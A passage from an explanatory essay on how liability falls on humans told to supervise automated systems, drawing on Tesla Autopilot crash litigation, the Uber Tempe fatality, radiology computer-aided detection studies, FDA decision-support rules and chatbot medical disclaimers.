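The second case was about a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee. His Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at about 65 miles per hour, hit a palm tree and caught fire, seriously injuring his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy. The lawsuit blamed Autopilot for the sudden turn. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October 2023 the Riverside jury found that the car had no manufacturing defect.

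A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one item differ from its maker's design. The Lee jury could reject that theory without deciding whether the design itself encouraged drivers to stop paying attention, or whether an ordinary person could follow the manual. So the verdict provides almost no information about supervision rules.

The jury cleared Tesla by nine votes to three, the minimum for a civil verdict in California, on the fourth day of deliberations, although Marquette Law School describes it as having had "no trouble" doing so.

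### The crash in Key Largo

George McGee bought his Model S early in 2019, partly to ease a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road with hardly any lighting. According to Insurance Journal, he was on hold with American Airlines, trying to change a flight. Autopilot was on, but he was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62 miles per hour. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

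The road ended at a T-junction. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car sounded no alarm and did not brake. About 66 seconds before impact, it had displayed a notice that the cruise control would not brake while the driver was overriding it, and 1.65 seconds before impact, it displayed a notice that Autopilot had aborted. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

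McGee understood the supervision rule and broke it. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for signs, and that driving safely was his job. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour.

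He had also broken it many times before. In three months of ownership he had received 23 strikeouts, many less than ten minutes apart. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout. Tesla's systems recorded all this, yet the company neither retrained him nor significantly restricted his use of the feature.

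McGee accepted in front of the jury that operating the car had been entirely his job, but he had counted on Autopilot to back him up when he slipped. He thought of it as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes, and he believed that it would stop for a parked car. He felt that it had "failed" him.

### Why the admission did not end the case

Tesla asked Bloom to rule before trial that McGee was the only cause of the crash. She refused, because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes if each was a substantial factor. McGee's admission established that he was one cause, but it could not rule out Tesla as another, and the plaintiffs had expert evidence that Tesla was one too.

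The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it was not built for and monitored drivers better. They also objected that Autopilot kept steering while McGee drove faster than the cruise control's limit, and said Tesla could foresee that these choices would make drivers complacent. Florida's test for a defective design covers reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, so the misuse defence could not defeat the claim on its own. McGee's 23 strikeouts made him look reckless, but they also showed that Tesla had been recording the behaviour the plaintiffs called foreseeable.

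The plaintiffs' evidence on cause had gaps. Moore conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run that stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert on how people interact with automation, thought the suspension rule in the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, since McGee would probably have lost access to Autopilot by then. But she could not know whether he would have used his phone anyway.

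At that stage the plaintiffs did not have to rule this out. Bloom had to draw reasonable inferences in their favour, and a jury would decide whether the inferences were right.

Because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, Tesla could use McGee's breach only to argue that he was to blame. But Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because the victims, as bystanders, had never relied on anything Tesla said about it.

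### Instructions and warnings

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether people would see the danger in relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and Tesla had given them reasons not to. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said in 2016 that cars on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. A Tesla commercial had said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that by the following year at the latest "having a human intervene will decrease safety".

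There was less evidence that anyone was confused. McGee did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase, and nothing showed that he had seen the commercial. Cummings had no study showing that the name confused users. A Tesla-commissioned survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but for a popular car it amounts to many drivers.

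Bloom then considered the messages on the car's screen. Under Florida law, a warning should mention the danger of ignoring it, such as death or serious injury. The screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what might happen if they didn't. She treated these messages as instructions, which do not by themselves satisfy a maker's duty to warn. A verify clause that only tells users to check the output also leaves out what might happen if they don't.

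The manual described the danger in passages that Bloom said appeared clear and accurate, but McGee had never read it. In Florida, that usually defeats a claim that the warnings were inadequate, since better wording would not have reached someone who did not read them. But the plaintiffs argued that McGee had not read the manual partly because Tesla had put it in an electronic file that was hard to use. Bloom decided that a jury should consider whether Tesla was at fault for his failure to read it.

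### How $329 million became $243 million

The trial took three weeks in the summer of 2025. The jury deliberated for less than a day and put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. The total was $329 million (Exlitem, *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash*, 2026).

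Tesla owed only its own share of the losses, about a third. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that the jury awarded Benavides's parents $59 million, which leaves $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of those awards was about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. Adding the punitive damages, which were not reduced for its share of fault, gives about $243 million.

McGee's share was the other 67 per cent, about $86 million. He had settled with the Benavides family in 2021 for a confidential amount. A private motorist is unlikely to have paid anything close to $86 million, so a large part of the compensation the jury thought the victims deserved will probably never reach them. McGee's breach thus shifted most of the blame to him, and the victims bore most of the cost.

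If McGee himself had been injured, his claim would have gone much worse. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that in most states a driver who is 67 per cent at fault recovers nothing. In such a case, the same jury could have made the same findings about Tesla's design and left the company owing no compensation. The size of the verdict is therefore a poor guide to how a typical driver's claim would go.

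The punitive award was nearly five times the compensation that Tesla owed. Defence lawyers at the firm WSHB attribute it to the marketing evidence, which they say can inflame jurors even when the driver's negligence is undisputed. Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because investigators had warned Tesla about the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads, Tesla could have prevented it, and a jury could conclude that the company had recklessly declined to do so. On that view, more frequent violations by drivers made Tesla's failure to enforce the rule look worse.

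Tesla could have paid less. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million and the company refused.

### The appeal

In August 2025 Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or cut the damages. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, that it had no duty to warn and that it had given extensive warnings anyway. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes its complaint that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In February 2026 Bloom refused, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*. (Despite that headline, this was a ruling by the trial judge on a motion to her own court.)

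Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. On 9 July, it and three other trade groups had filed a brief supporting Tesla, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The groups argue that buyers in 2019 would not have expected geofencing, camera monitoring of drivers or automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, because these were not standard in the industry. They add that such features have drawbacks, since a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for nothing and be hit from behind. They also argue that if offering one safety feature obliges makers to add others, makers will stop offering the first.

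The point about braking is good, and the warning about incentives also deserves to be taken seriously. Geofencing is a harder case for them, because Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable for Autosteer and written that limit in the manual. The plaintiffs were asking Tesla to build the same limit into the software.

The Chamber and its allies also write that McGee "overrode every safety feature" of the car, but the trial record is less clear. He had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20 per cent, and both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged to some degree. They disagreed about whether he had disabled the emergency brakes.

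In a brief reported by Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensation. Tesla had made the same argument to Bloom, and had also argued that the US Constitution allowed punitive damages no greater than the net compensation. It also wanted the victims' total losses reduced from $129 million to at most $69 million. The table shows what Tesla would pay in each case, with its 33 per cent share unchanged.

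| Outcome | Tesla's share of the losses | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment as it stands | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| The same limit, with total losses cut to $69m | $22.8m | $22.8m | $45.5m |

How much Tesla gains by showing that the driver broke a rule depends on whether the court calculates punitive damages from gross or net compensation. As the judgment stands, each percentage point of fault that moves from Tesla to the driver saves Tesla $1.29 million. If the court ties punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, each point would save about $5.2 million, because punitive damages would fall too. A manufacturer would then have four times the financial incentive to search the record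 for driver breaches, even when a jury had found its own conduct reckless.

Tesla also argues that it should get a new trial if any one of the theories the jury heard lacks support in the evidence. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, the plaintiffs could win on geofencing but lose on the warnings and still face a new trial.

### Settlements since the verdict

No later Autopilot case seems to have reached a verdict. In June 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash involved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system, which also requires the driver to supervise. The crash led to a federal defect investigation, according to *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (Claims Journal, 2026).

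In September, Tesla settled another case shortly before its jury trial (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire engine parked across a California highway at about 70 miles per hour. His brother Caleb, in the passenger seat, was badly hurt. The settlement terms are confidential.

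The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) attributes that settlement to a May 2025 ruling in which Judge Vince Chhabria called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the family to pursue a fraud claim over Musk's statements. The ruling may have helped, but Tesla settled 16 months later, after the Florida verdict showed how a jury might respond to that kind of evidence.

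Because settlements are confidential, it is hard to say how much breaking a supervision rule now affects the outcome of these disputes. Tesla's trial record of two wins and one loss is not a fair sample either, because Tesla chooses which cases to settle and presumably takes to trial those it expects to win. However, Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla dropped the word "Autopilot" from its marketing in California to avoid trouble with regulators there.

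### The test driver in Tempe

A jury could divide the blame for the Key Largo crash between a driver and a company, but the criminal courts dealt only with the driver after Uber's test car crashed in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018 the car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, had been looking down.

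The NTSB concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also named contributing causes at Uber, including poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. Uber had cameras in the cabin but rarely reviewed the footage. Some months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody else in the car to notice if she neglected her duties.

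Uber's design choices mattered too. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also programmed the car to wait one second after recognising an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was in control. The company relied on Vasquez to catch what the software missed, but she had little time to react once it failed.

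In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Elish cited coverage of this crash as an example of the tendency to blame the nearest human, and the prosecution showed the same tendency.

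The difference is better explained by criminal law than by a wish to protect the company. Criminal law does not divide fault into shares such as 67 and 33 per cent, and the prosecution has to prove each defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It is much easier to prove that one person was not watching the road than that a company's scattered decisions about staffing, software and video review amounted to a crime. Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, though no court ever assessed its share of the fault.

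Vasquez had a stronger duty than McGee in one respect, because watching the road was her paid job. But Uber had far more control over her than Tesla had over a customer. It chose her shifts, trained her, filmed her and decided she would work alone. An employer that could make a supervision rule easier to follow, and doesn't, contributes more to the breach than a company selling to strangers.

### Whether the drivers were simply careless

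McGee was speeding and groping for a phone as he approached a junction. Lee had been drinking. In another case that Tesla settled, Walter Huang was playing a game on his phone when his car hit a concrete barrier and he died. One can reasonably object that these men broke ordinary traffic rules, which every licensed driver knows and most follow, and that the cases have little to do with rules that nobody can follow.

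Drivers can follow some supervision rules, such as a ban on searching for a phone at 62 miles per hour. McGee's breach mattered because he would have seen the junction if he had looked up. The jury evidently agreed, assigning him two thirds of the blame.

The objection is weaker for the rule about roads. Driving on Card Sound Road is not careless, and McGee's car let him turn Autopilot on there. He could only have learned that he was breaking a rule by reading the manual, which he, like many car owners, never opened. The plaintiffs also tied this breach most directly to Tesla's design, because Tesla could have prevented it with software.

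Marquette Law School notes that every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver. This is weak evidence about whether Autopilot makes drivers more distracted. The system depends on the driver to catch its mistakes, and an attentive driver usually does, so nearly all fatal crashes would involve distracted drivers either way.

To tell whether the system makes drivers less attentive, one would have to compare how often they look away with it on and off. The two sides in *Benavides* disagreed about this, and Cummings's claim that Autopilot lulled McGee into dropping his guard was an expert's inference, not a measurement. NHTSA's findings across many crashes support her, as does older research on complacency among people who supervise reliable machines. This evidence makes it likely that the design contributed to inattention in general, but it cannot show how much it contributed on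 Card Sound Road. The jury's 33 per cent is best read as a judgment under that uncertainty.

In some crashes the design of the supervision system barely matters. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 in Texas that crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A better attention monitor would probably not have prevented that. In McGee's crash, by contrast, he could not have relied on Autopilot if it had been unavailable on Card Sound Road.

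## Medical AI that a clinician must check

McGee acquired a duty to supervise his car when he bought it, whereas a radiologist, a doctor who interprets X-rays and other scans, has to examine the images with or without software. Clinicians are also trained to recognise a wrong answer and can lose their licence for carelessness, so one would expect them to comply with a verify clause better than almost any other users. Radiology is a good test of this because radiologists have worked with software that marks suspicious spots since the late 1990s.

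### Reading first, then looking at the marks

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a computer system that marks areas of concern on mammograms. The approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes it as a tool for drawing the radiologist's attention to those areas after an initial reading. The technology became known as computer-aided detection, or CAD.

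The FDA approved a similar system, Second Look, in January 2002. The agency's *Second Look* page tells radiologists to read the films in their usual way before they look at the software's marks. They must not drop a concern because the software did not mark it, and they should expect most marks not to be cancer.

A radiologist who followed both instructions could add findings after seeing the software's marks but could not remove any. The software might waste her time or lead to extra tests for healthy women, but it could not make her miss a cancer she would have caught alone.

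Makers of newer tools can be less specific. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared BAC, software from DeepHealth that looks for calcium deposits in the arteries of the breast. DeepHealth calls it "an adjunct tool", meaning that it supplements the physician's own review and does not replace it. In its summary, the company does not specify whether physicians must review the images before they see the software's result. DeepHealth's cancer-detection software, which the FDA cleared in August 2025, is also an adjunct, according to Innolitics' *K251873* (2025), an entry in a database of clearances.

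DeepHealth tested BAC without physicians on 850 digital mammograms. The software found the deposits in 96 per cent of the 150 mammograms that had them and correctly cleared 88.4 per cent of the other 700, giving 144 correct alerts, 81 false alarms and 6 misses. A physician who re-examined only the 225 flagged mammograms could correct the false alarms but none of the misses. To find the misses, she would have to check all 625 mammograms that the software had cleared, about 104 for each miss. The duty to check covers both groups, but a busy physician is much more likely to re-examine the flagged mammograms than the cleared ones.

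### Whether radiologists kept to the order

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) for fewer than 5 per cent of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined whether women had benefited from CAD. It compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009, and used cancer registries to find which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. The radiologists caught 85.3 per cent of the cancers with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could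 easily be due to chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without the software. They caught 89.6 per cent of the cancers without it and 83.3 per cent with it. Radiologists who followed the FDA's instructions should not have done worse with the software, so this result suggests that some did not follow them. They may have dismissed a spot because the software had not marked it, or read less carefully the first time because they knew the software would follow. Even a record of who looked at what and when would not show the second kind of breach.

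That evidence is only suggestive. The two sets of mammograms may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the result was only barely statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues urge caution and cite laboratory studies with conflicting findings. In one, radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, which the FDA had warned them about. In another, the marks had no effect on their judgments.

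Following the instructions also takes time. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which readers took 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 seconds with it. At that rate, CAD adds about 33 minutes to a batch of 100 mammograms.

Schwartz and colleagues timed ten radiologists reading 1,832 mammograms in weekend sessions, when there were few interruptions. Each additional mark lengthened a typical reading by 4.35 per cent, or about five seconds on a two-minute reading. The researchers had suspected that radiologists saved time by ignoring the marks when there were many, but this result is evidence that the radiologists did look at the marks, as the instructions required. It cannot show whether they had read the images first, because the researchers measured only the time between one signed report and the next.

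On the most optimistic view of CAD, according to Lehman and colleagues, it would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while producing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At five seconds a mark, a radiologist would spend roughly three to six hours dismissing false marks for each extra cancer found. A hospital might reasonably think a cancer found early is worth six hours. The harder problem is staying attentive, since the one useful mark looks much like the thousands of false ones.

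Newer AI can reduce the number of false marks, but clinicians still work under time pressure. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians over-rely on automated advice more when they are rushed or overloaded. It adds that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce workload, so clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. Requiring a full check of everything the AI produces therefore conflicts with the goal of saving time.

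### The exemption for advice a clinician can check

Checking can also decide whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added section 520(o)(1)(E) to US device law, which excludes some "clinical decision support", meaning software that advises clinicians on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Makers can sell excluded software without prior FDA review.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

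1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

Mammography software doesn't meet the first condition, and software that advises patients directly doesn't meet the third. The fourth condition is a verify clause that also places an obligation on the maker. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, on what kinds of patients, and with what results. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unusual data about the patient. Makers should give clinicians enough background to check the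 output, even if the software is proprietary. The FDA advises putting the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader.

The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency will regulate it as a device.

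According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA reasons that automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert prompted them, and that urgency makes this worse. None of the chatbot providers whose terms Pandit and colleagues read made a similar allowance for users in a hurry.

The exemption has gaps, however. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, though the firm was commenting on a version that the agency replaced three weeks later. Even without an emergency, a doctor with ten minutes for each patient may not have time to read about a validation study.

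A bigger weakness is that the fourth condition depends on what the maker intends and provides, not on what clinicians do. The FDA mentions that developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but outside those cases a maker could qualify by publishing a good explanation that no doctor opens.

The maker of a medical AI has two reasons to insist that the clinician is in charge. The claim helps keep the product out of FDA review, and after an accident the maker's lawyers can use it to argue that the clinician should have caught the error. But a maker that relies on the exemption from review must also give clinicians the information they need to check the product's output. If it left out the data or the limits of its testing, the doctor can reply that nobody could have done the review the maker promised to make possible.

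Urgency is a reason for the FDA to examine the software itself, but FDA review doesn't end the clinician's duty. BAC is a regulated device, yet its maker warns physicians not to base decisions on it alone.

### Contracts that hold the vendor harmless

Hospitals also take on responsibility for errors through the contracts they sign. A hold-harmless clause is a customer's promise not to hold the vendor responsible for certain losses. In 2009 Ross Koppel and David Kreda, a software designer, criticised such clauses in the medical journal JAMA. They were writing about health information technology in general, such as the systems doctors use to order drugs, and not about AI.

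In RT Magazine's *HIT manufacturers deserve more liability for medical errors*, Koppel writes that vendors argue they cannot practise medicine, so clinicians should be accountable for identifying errors that faulty software causes. Koppel replies that the software can create serious or even deadly risks that clinicians cannot foresee.

Each side is right about some errors. If a program suggests ten times the normal dose for a child, a doctor should notice, and the vendor cannot examine the child. But if the program silently drops an allergy from a patient's record, the record still looks normal to the doctor. She could find the error only by asking the patient again about everything the system was supposed to store.

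Koppel also objected that most of these contracts prohibited hospitals from disclosing problems with the software, even to its other customers. This made the clinician's duty harder to perform, because one hospital might have learned from a near miss which screen to distrust while doctors at another had to discover it for themselves.

According to Penn Medicine's announcement of the JAMA article, Koppel and Kreda proposed that professional organisations declare blanket clauses inconsistent with professional practice, and that Congress recognise vendors' responsibility for safety, much as it had with carmakers and seat belts. The American Medical Informatics Association later issued a position paper calling hold-harmless clauses unethical, according to CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011).

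None of this shows how common the clauses are in contracts for medical AI today. The criticism is more than 15 years old. Terms may also vary widely between hospitals, because a hospital, unlike a chatbot user, can ask its lawyers to negotiate the clause's removal.

If a clause does survive, the patient can still sue the vendor, but a hospital that has also agreed to indemnify the vendor would have to reimburse it for whatever the patient won.

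### How mock jurors judged a missed finding

Contracts and labels matter less if juries ignore them. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how the public judges a radiologist who misses an abnormality (*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Brown University, 2025). According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by the radiology software vendor AZmed, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The five versions of the case differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had caught the abnormality.

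When the AI flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants judged the radiologist liable. When the AI missed it too, 50.0 per cent did. For lung cancer the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same, but the AI's output changed the judgment. Bernstein warns that missing something the AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

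The participants had some reason for this. A correct alert shows that the abnormality was detectable and that the radiologist was prompted to look again. But without the software, this evidence would not have existed, and lawyers would have had to rely on experts disagreeing about what a competent radiologist would have seen.

Some participants were also told that half of the AI's alerts were false. Among them, 48.8 per cent judged the radiologist liable for the brain bleed, down from 72.9 per cent without that information and about the same as when the AI had also missed the bleed. The size of the drop is surprising, because an alert still meant an even chance of a brain bleed, which gave the radiologist good reason to look again. Perhaps participants took the figure to mean that the AI was no better than guessing.

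A vendor's openness about its AI's errors affects how much blame the clinician gets. Publishing the false-alarm rate gives doctors a defence, because without it jurors are free to assume that the AI was reliable.

In a follow-up study in 2026, the researchers tested whether a more careful procedure would make jurors less likely to blame a radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. In the case they used, the AI had flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Of the mock jurors, 75 per cent considered him at fault if he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53 per cent if he had looked at it twice.

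Reading twice is close to what the FDA asked of mammogram readers. Following such a rule would therefore have given the radiologist considerable protection, even though it had not prevented the miss. It would also have taken some of the time the software was supposed to save, and Radiology Business reports that the researchers want practices to weigh that trade-off.

Participants in the experiments read short descriptions, whereas jurors in a trial hear from experts and argue with one another. AJMC (2026) adds that the follow-up cannot predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI has missed the abnormality. The experiments are better evidence that AI output shifts blame than of how much blame it would shift in court.

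### Blame for following and blame for overriding

Patil and two colleagues argue more broadly in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article that doctors can be blamed for following AI advice that turns out to be wrong and for overriding advice that turns out to be right. To avoid blame, they need to know in advance which advice to trust. Co-author Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins says this puts "an immense, almost superhuman, burden" on physicians (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025)).

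Bernstein's results suggest that radiologists risk blame for wrongly agreeing with an AI, but are more likely to be blamed for wrongly overriding it. Between 50 and 64 per cent of participants, depending on the disease, judged the radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI that had wrongly cleared the scan, while 73 to 79 per cent judged the radiologist liable for dismissing a correct alert.

The first experiment left out a third case, in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy. Every radiologist in it had failed to report a real abnormality. A patient sent for an unnecessary biopsy has usually suffered less than one whose disease was missed, and has less reason to sue. A radiologist who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to act on alerts even when she doubts them, which would mean more tests for patients.

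Drug-interaction warnings create a similar problem. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* examines the malpractice implications of software that issues them. If a doctor dismisses 200 irrelevant warnings and one that mattered, a reviewer reading the log will see only that she dismissed the one that mattered, unless somebody asks about the other 200.

Doctors decide every day whether to trust laboratory results and colleagues' opinions, so one can object that deciding whom to trust requires nothing superhuman. But doctors usually know roughly how often a standard test is wrong, and over the years they learn which colleagues are reliable. They have much less to go on when their software changes with an update and the vendor does not publish its error rate.

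### Whether checking is simply the job

The best defense of the makers is that professionals are paid to check the output. DeepHealth sells BAC to physicians who are federally qualified to read mammograms, whereas a builder who asks a chatbot about a beam has no engineering degree. It asks the physicians to do what they already did before the software existed. Doctors also carry malpractice insurance and, unlike the vendor, can examine the patient.

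Doctors' own organisations support this division of labour. The American College of Physicians wants AI to assist doctors with clinical decisions, not to make those decisions for them. A profession that insists on making the final decision cannot easily object to being held responsible for it.

This reply refutes the claim that clinicians cannot check at all. Radiologists read mammograms without software for decades, and those whom Schwartz and colleagues timed spent longer on images with more marks. The reply gives weaker support to the claim that clinicians can check everything at the pace their employers set. Radiologists seldom decide alone which software the hospital buys or how many scans they must read in a day.

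The hospital makes those choices, much as Uber chose to leave Vasquez alone in the test car. In the United States, an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence, so a hospital that employs its radiologists has some financial reason to give them time for the check. That incentive is weaker if the radiologists are independent contractors, as many are.

A more radical objection is that the human check may do harm. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 and posted on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, argues that AI working alone is likely to surpass physicians working with AI on cognitive medical tasks. Medical Economics reports that the essay draws on studies in medicine and other fields, which suggest that once AI is consistently better than people, adding a person makes the results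 worse.

Khosla Ventures has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and some of the medical evidence comes from simulated examinations rather than hospital wards. But the mechanism is plausible, because a clinician who cannot tell the AI's errors from her own will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right.

If the essay is right about a particular task, requiring clinicians to check the system would make patients' results somewhat less accurate while still giving the maker a clinician to blame. If the maker sold the same system to work alone, it could not blame a missed check. The FDA would also treat the system as a device, since the exemption does not cover software intended to replace a clinician's judgment. The maker therefore has two reasons to keep calling its product an aid, even after it outperforms the clinicians who are supposed to check it.

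## Health advice from chatbots and its disclaimers

A radiologist can catch a mistake by mammography software before it affects the patient, but a chatbot answers the patient directly. Providers try to restore a doctor's check through terms telling users that output cannot replace professional advice. In July 2026 OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment". Quartz (2026) reports that he also pointed to the terms of service, which address this explicitly.

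OpenAI knows that people often ask ChatGPT about their health. Its January 2026 report put the number at 40 million users a day, according to *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters story carried by ARY News. The company also encourages these questions. When it released GPT-5, it made clear that ChatGPT was now a place to get help with them, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*.

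In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, where users can upload their medical records and get personalised advice. OpenAI described the service as a way "to support, not replace, medical care", a phrase quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which began one of the lawsuits described below. The phrase implies that the user already gets some medical care.

### Disclaimers in models' answers

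Few users read the terms, but a chatbot could repeat the warning in its answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models did this. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 in each of five categories (symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results). Between February and April 2025, they asked each of 17 language models every question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated explicitly that it was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice.

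| Year of the models | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | 0.97% |

The trend is less smooth than the averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2 per cent of its answers. If all nine models counted equally in that year's average, the other eight averaged only about 1.3 per cent, so at most developers the disclaimers had nearly disappeared a year earlier than the table suggests. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

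Disclaimers were also scarce on some topics where a user might need them most. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but in 0.3 per cent of its answers about medicines and their interactions. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 2.5 per cent of answers about medicines, the lowest rate, and in 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies.

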